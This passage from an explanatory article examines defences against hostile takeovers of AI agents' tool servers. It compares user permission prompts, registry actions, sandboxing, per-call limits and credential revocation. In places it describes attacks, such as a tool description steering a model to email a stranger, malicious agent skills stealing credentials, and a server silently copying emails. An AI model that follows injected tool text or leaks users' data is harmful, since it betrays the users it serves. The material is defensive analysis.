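Users describe their own reviewing more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half said they read permission requests carefully, though a third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that failures of user review contributed to the problems in 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect of the action clear.

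A warning about a new owner would be much rarer than these prompts, and 64 percent of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at unexpected requests. Anthropic's usage data also suggests that people push back on some questions, since Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of proposed plans. However, they may reject a plan because they want something else, so this doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

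The closest precedent is SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, and it is discouraging. SSH remembers each machine's key and warns the user if it changes. *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) describes a planned test of whether people would notice a false key that resembled the real one. Gutmann first asked the support staff of two large organisations, with several thousand computer-literate users, how often anyone had contacted them to verify a changed key. They could not recall any case in several years, so he dropped the experiment. This evidence rests on staff memory, and most of the changes were probably routine. But changes to a tool server's key would also usually be routine, and users would be even less likely to reach someone who could confirm the new key.

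None of these studies tested a warning about a change of owner. An experiment could replace one prompt in an ordinary session with such a warning, using honest buyers for some participants and suspicious ones for others. It would have to measure both how many people rejected the honest buyers and how many accepted the suspicious ones. It could also compare a warning that gives only the names of the old and new owners with a message such as "This server can read your calendar, and a different company now runs it."

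### Who should decide

A registry can act for all its users at once, sometimes without asking them to decide anything. For example, PyPI stops trusting an e-mail address when its domain expires. Registries should automate such responses. When WordPress.org's scanner flagged a backdoor in July 2026, a person still had to act. *Automated security review for plugin releases* reports that the team closed the plugin 26 minutes after Wordfence alerted them.

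Registries also have too few people to investigate every sale. According to the same WordPress.org blog, the queue of new plugins awaiting review reached about 1,050 in April, and new reviewers need about two months of training. The official MCP registry could hide Daybook's entry, but Tom's client would keep connecting to the address.

The client can stop that connection and withhold the token. Kraishan therefore recommends that clients, without waiting for the registry to improve, record each server's host and package fingerprint at first use and tell the user if either changes. But a client's developer has a commercial reason to limit interruptions and knows little about what a particular calendar contains.

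An employer knows more about the stakes and can ask a supplier who its new owner is. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* adds that an internal catalogue needs a way for staff to request additions, because they may otherwise run the servers they want in containers or virtual machines, where the security team may not notice them. This arrangement doesn't help someone like Tom, who uses Daybook at home.

These roles can be divided, so the dispute is mainly about who makes the final decision. A trial could partly settle it by measuring how many honest servers each party blocks and how many hostile ones it lets through, but somebody must still decide whether a registry may cut off a server that a user wants to keep.

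### Limiting what a server can reach

A fourth view is that some takeovers will get past every check, as two of the three did at Daybook. Its supporters would put more effort into restricting what each server can reach, so that a hostile owner gains less.

Bishop Fox's program selfpwn shows what is at risk on a developer's machine by searching for files that any local tool server could read when it runs under the user's account. It looks for login keys, cloud and database credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, build system tokens, and command history. In the published run, it found a private login key and a file of Amazon cloud credentials, among other things. Both files were marked as readable only by their owner, but that gave no protection because the server ran as the owner.

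Bishop Fox had planted those credentials for a training exercise, so the run shows what kinds of file are exposed, not how many a typical developer has. Attackers do look for such credentials. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a campaign of malicious agent skills in July 2026 that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens.

A local server can run in a container or other sandbox that exposes only one folder. A calculator needs no files, so its sandbox can expose none, and a hostile buyer would have no files to steal. The company can also restrict which internet addresses the server may contact. This would block a program that sends stolen keys to an unfamiliar machine, but it would not have stopped postmark-mcp. That server sent its hidden copies of emails through Postmark, which any sensible list of permitted addresses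 would have included.

Restrictions can also apply to individual calls. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConLeash, a program that sits between the client and its servers. When the agent first tries to send a file, the user can permit only certain files and recipients, and ConLeash asks again if a later call goes beyond them. In tests on 984 recorded sequences of calls, it let 98.3 percent of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4 percent of calls that exceeded the permission. In a user study, 16 people chose these narrow standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they chose blanket ones in an ordinary client.

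The researchers did not design ConLeash to handle malicious servers. It might still help if a hostile calculator tool's description led the model to email a stranger, since the recipient would be outside the permitted group. However, it checks the call before the server receives it, so it could not detect a mail server adding a hidden recipient afterwards.

All of this takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. A stated limit also works only if the software enforces it. Li, Wu and colleagues found that when a skill's author lists the tools the skill may use, Claude Code applies the list but Anthropic's development kit for agents ignores it.

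The limits help least when a server needs wide access to do its job. If Tom uses Daybook only to find free time, he could let it see when he is busy but not the titles or guests of his appointments, if his calendar company offers that choice. But if he wants it to arrange meetings, whoever owns it will be able to read and change his appointments.

### Withdrawing access quickly

Once Tom learns of a takeover, the damage depends partly on how fast he can cut the server off. According to Li, Khabra and colleagues, MCP defines no way to revoke a permission a user has granted, so he has to revoke permissions through each product involved.

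If Tom removes Daybook from his client, the agent stops sending it new requests. But the thief in the second story still has the calendar credential and can keep reading his appointments directly, so Tom must also withdraw Daybook's access in the settings of the company that holds his calendar. For a hostile local server, Bishop Fox advises treating every credential in selfpwn's report as stolen and starting to cancel them. That could mean dozens of keys, and the LiteLLM case showed how easy it is to miss one. Before cancelling any, the user should disconnect the machine or check it for malware, in case the thief's program reacts to a cancelled token as Hades did.

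Removing the server may not undo the changes it made. After the Essential Plugin attack, anchor.host found affected plugins on 22 of its customers' sites and advised other site managers to check for leftover spam code. The attacker had also stored the controlling server's address in a public blockchain contract, which made it possible to move to a new domain if somebody shut down the old one.

Short-lived credentials reduce the need for a quick response. If the calendar company issued Daybook a credential that expired after a day, a thief who copied it and then lost access to Nora's machine could use it for a day at most. But Tom would have to sign in again every morning, and a thief who still ran the server would receive a new credential each time Tom signed in.
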